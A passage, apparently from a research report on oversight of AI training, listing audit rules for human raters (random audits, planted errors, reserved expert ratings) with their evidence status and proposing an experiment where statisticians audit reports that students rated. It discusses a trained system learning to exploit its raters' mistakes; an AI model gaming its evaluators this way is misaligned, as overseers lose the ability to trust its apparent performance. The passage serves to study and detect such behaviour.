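| Correct the grader's average with random audits | Tested on chatbots' answers, but untested on research reports |
| Have software check code and numbers before the expert reads | Used on AI research, but the saving in expert time is untested |
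| Split 50 reviews into 25, 15 and 10 | Untested |
| Plant errors to measure what alignment experts miss | Untested |
| Reserve some experts' ratings for testing | Untested |
| Repeat the audits as training continues | Untested |

The rules for preventing a system from exploiting its raters have the least evidence, partly because radiologists and lawyers seldom face cases that adapt to their mistakes. A project could test some of these rules with little alignment expertise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for non-specialists. For example, a team could train a system on students' ratings of statistical reports and have statisticians audit a random sample after each round. If the students passed a growing share of reports but the statisticians did not, the team could measure how quickly the gap grew and whether reserved raters or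 planted errors gave an earlier warning.
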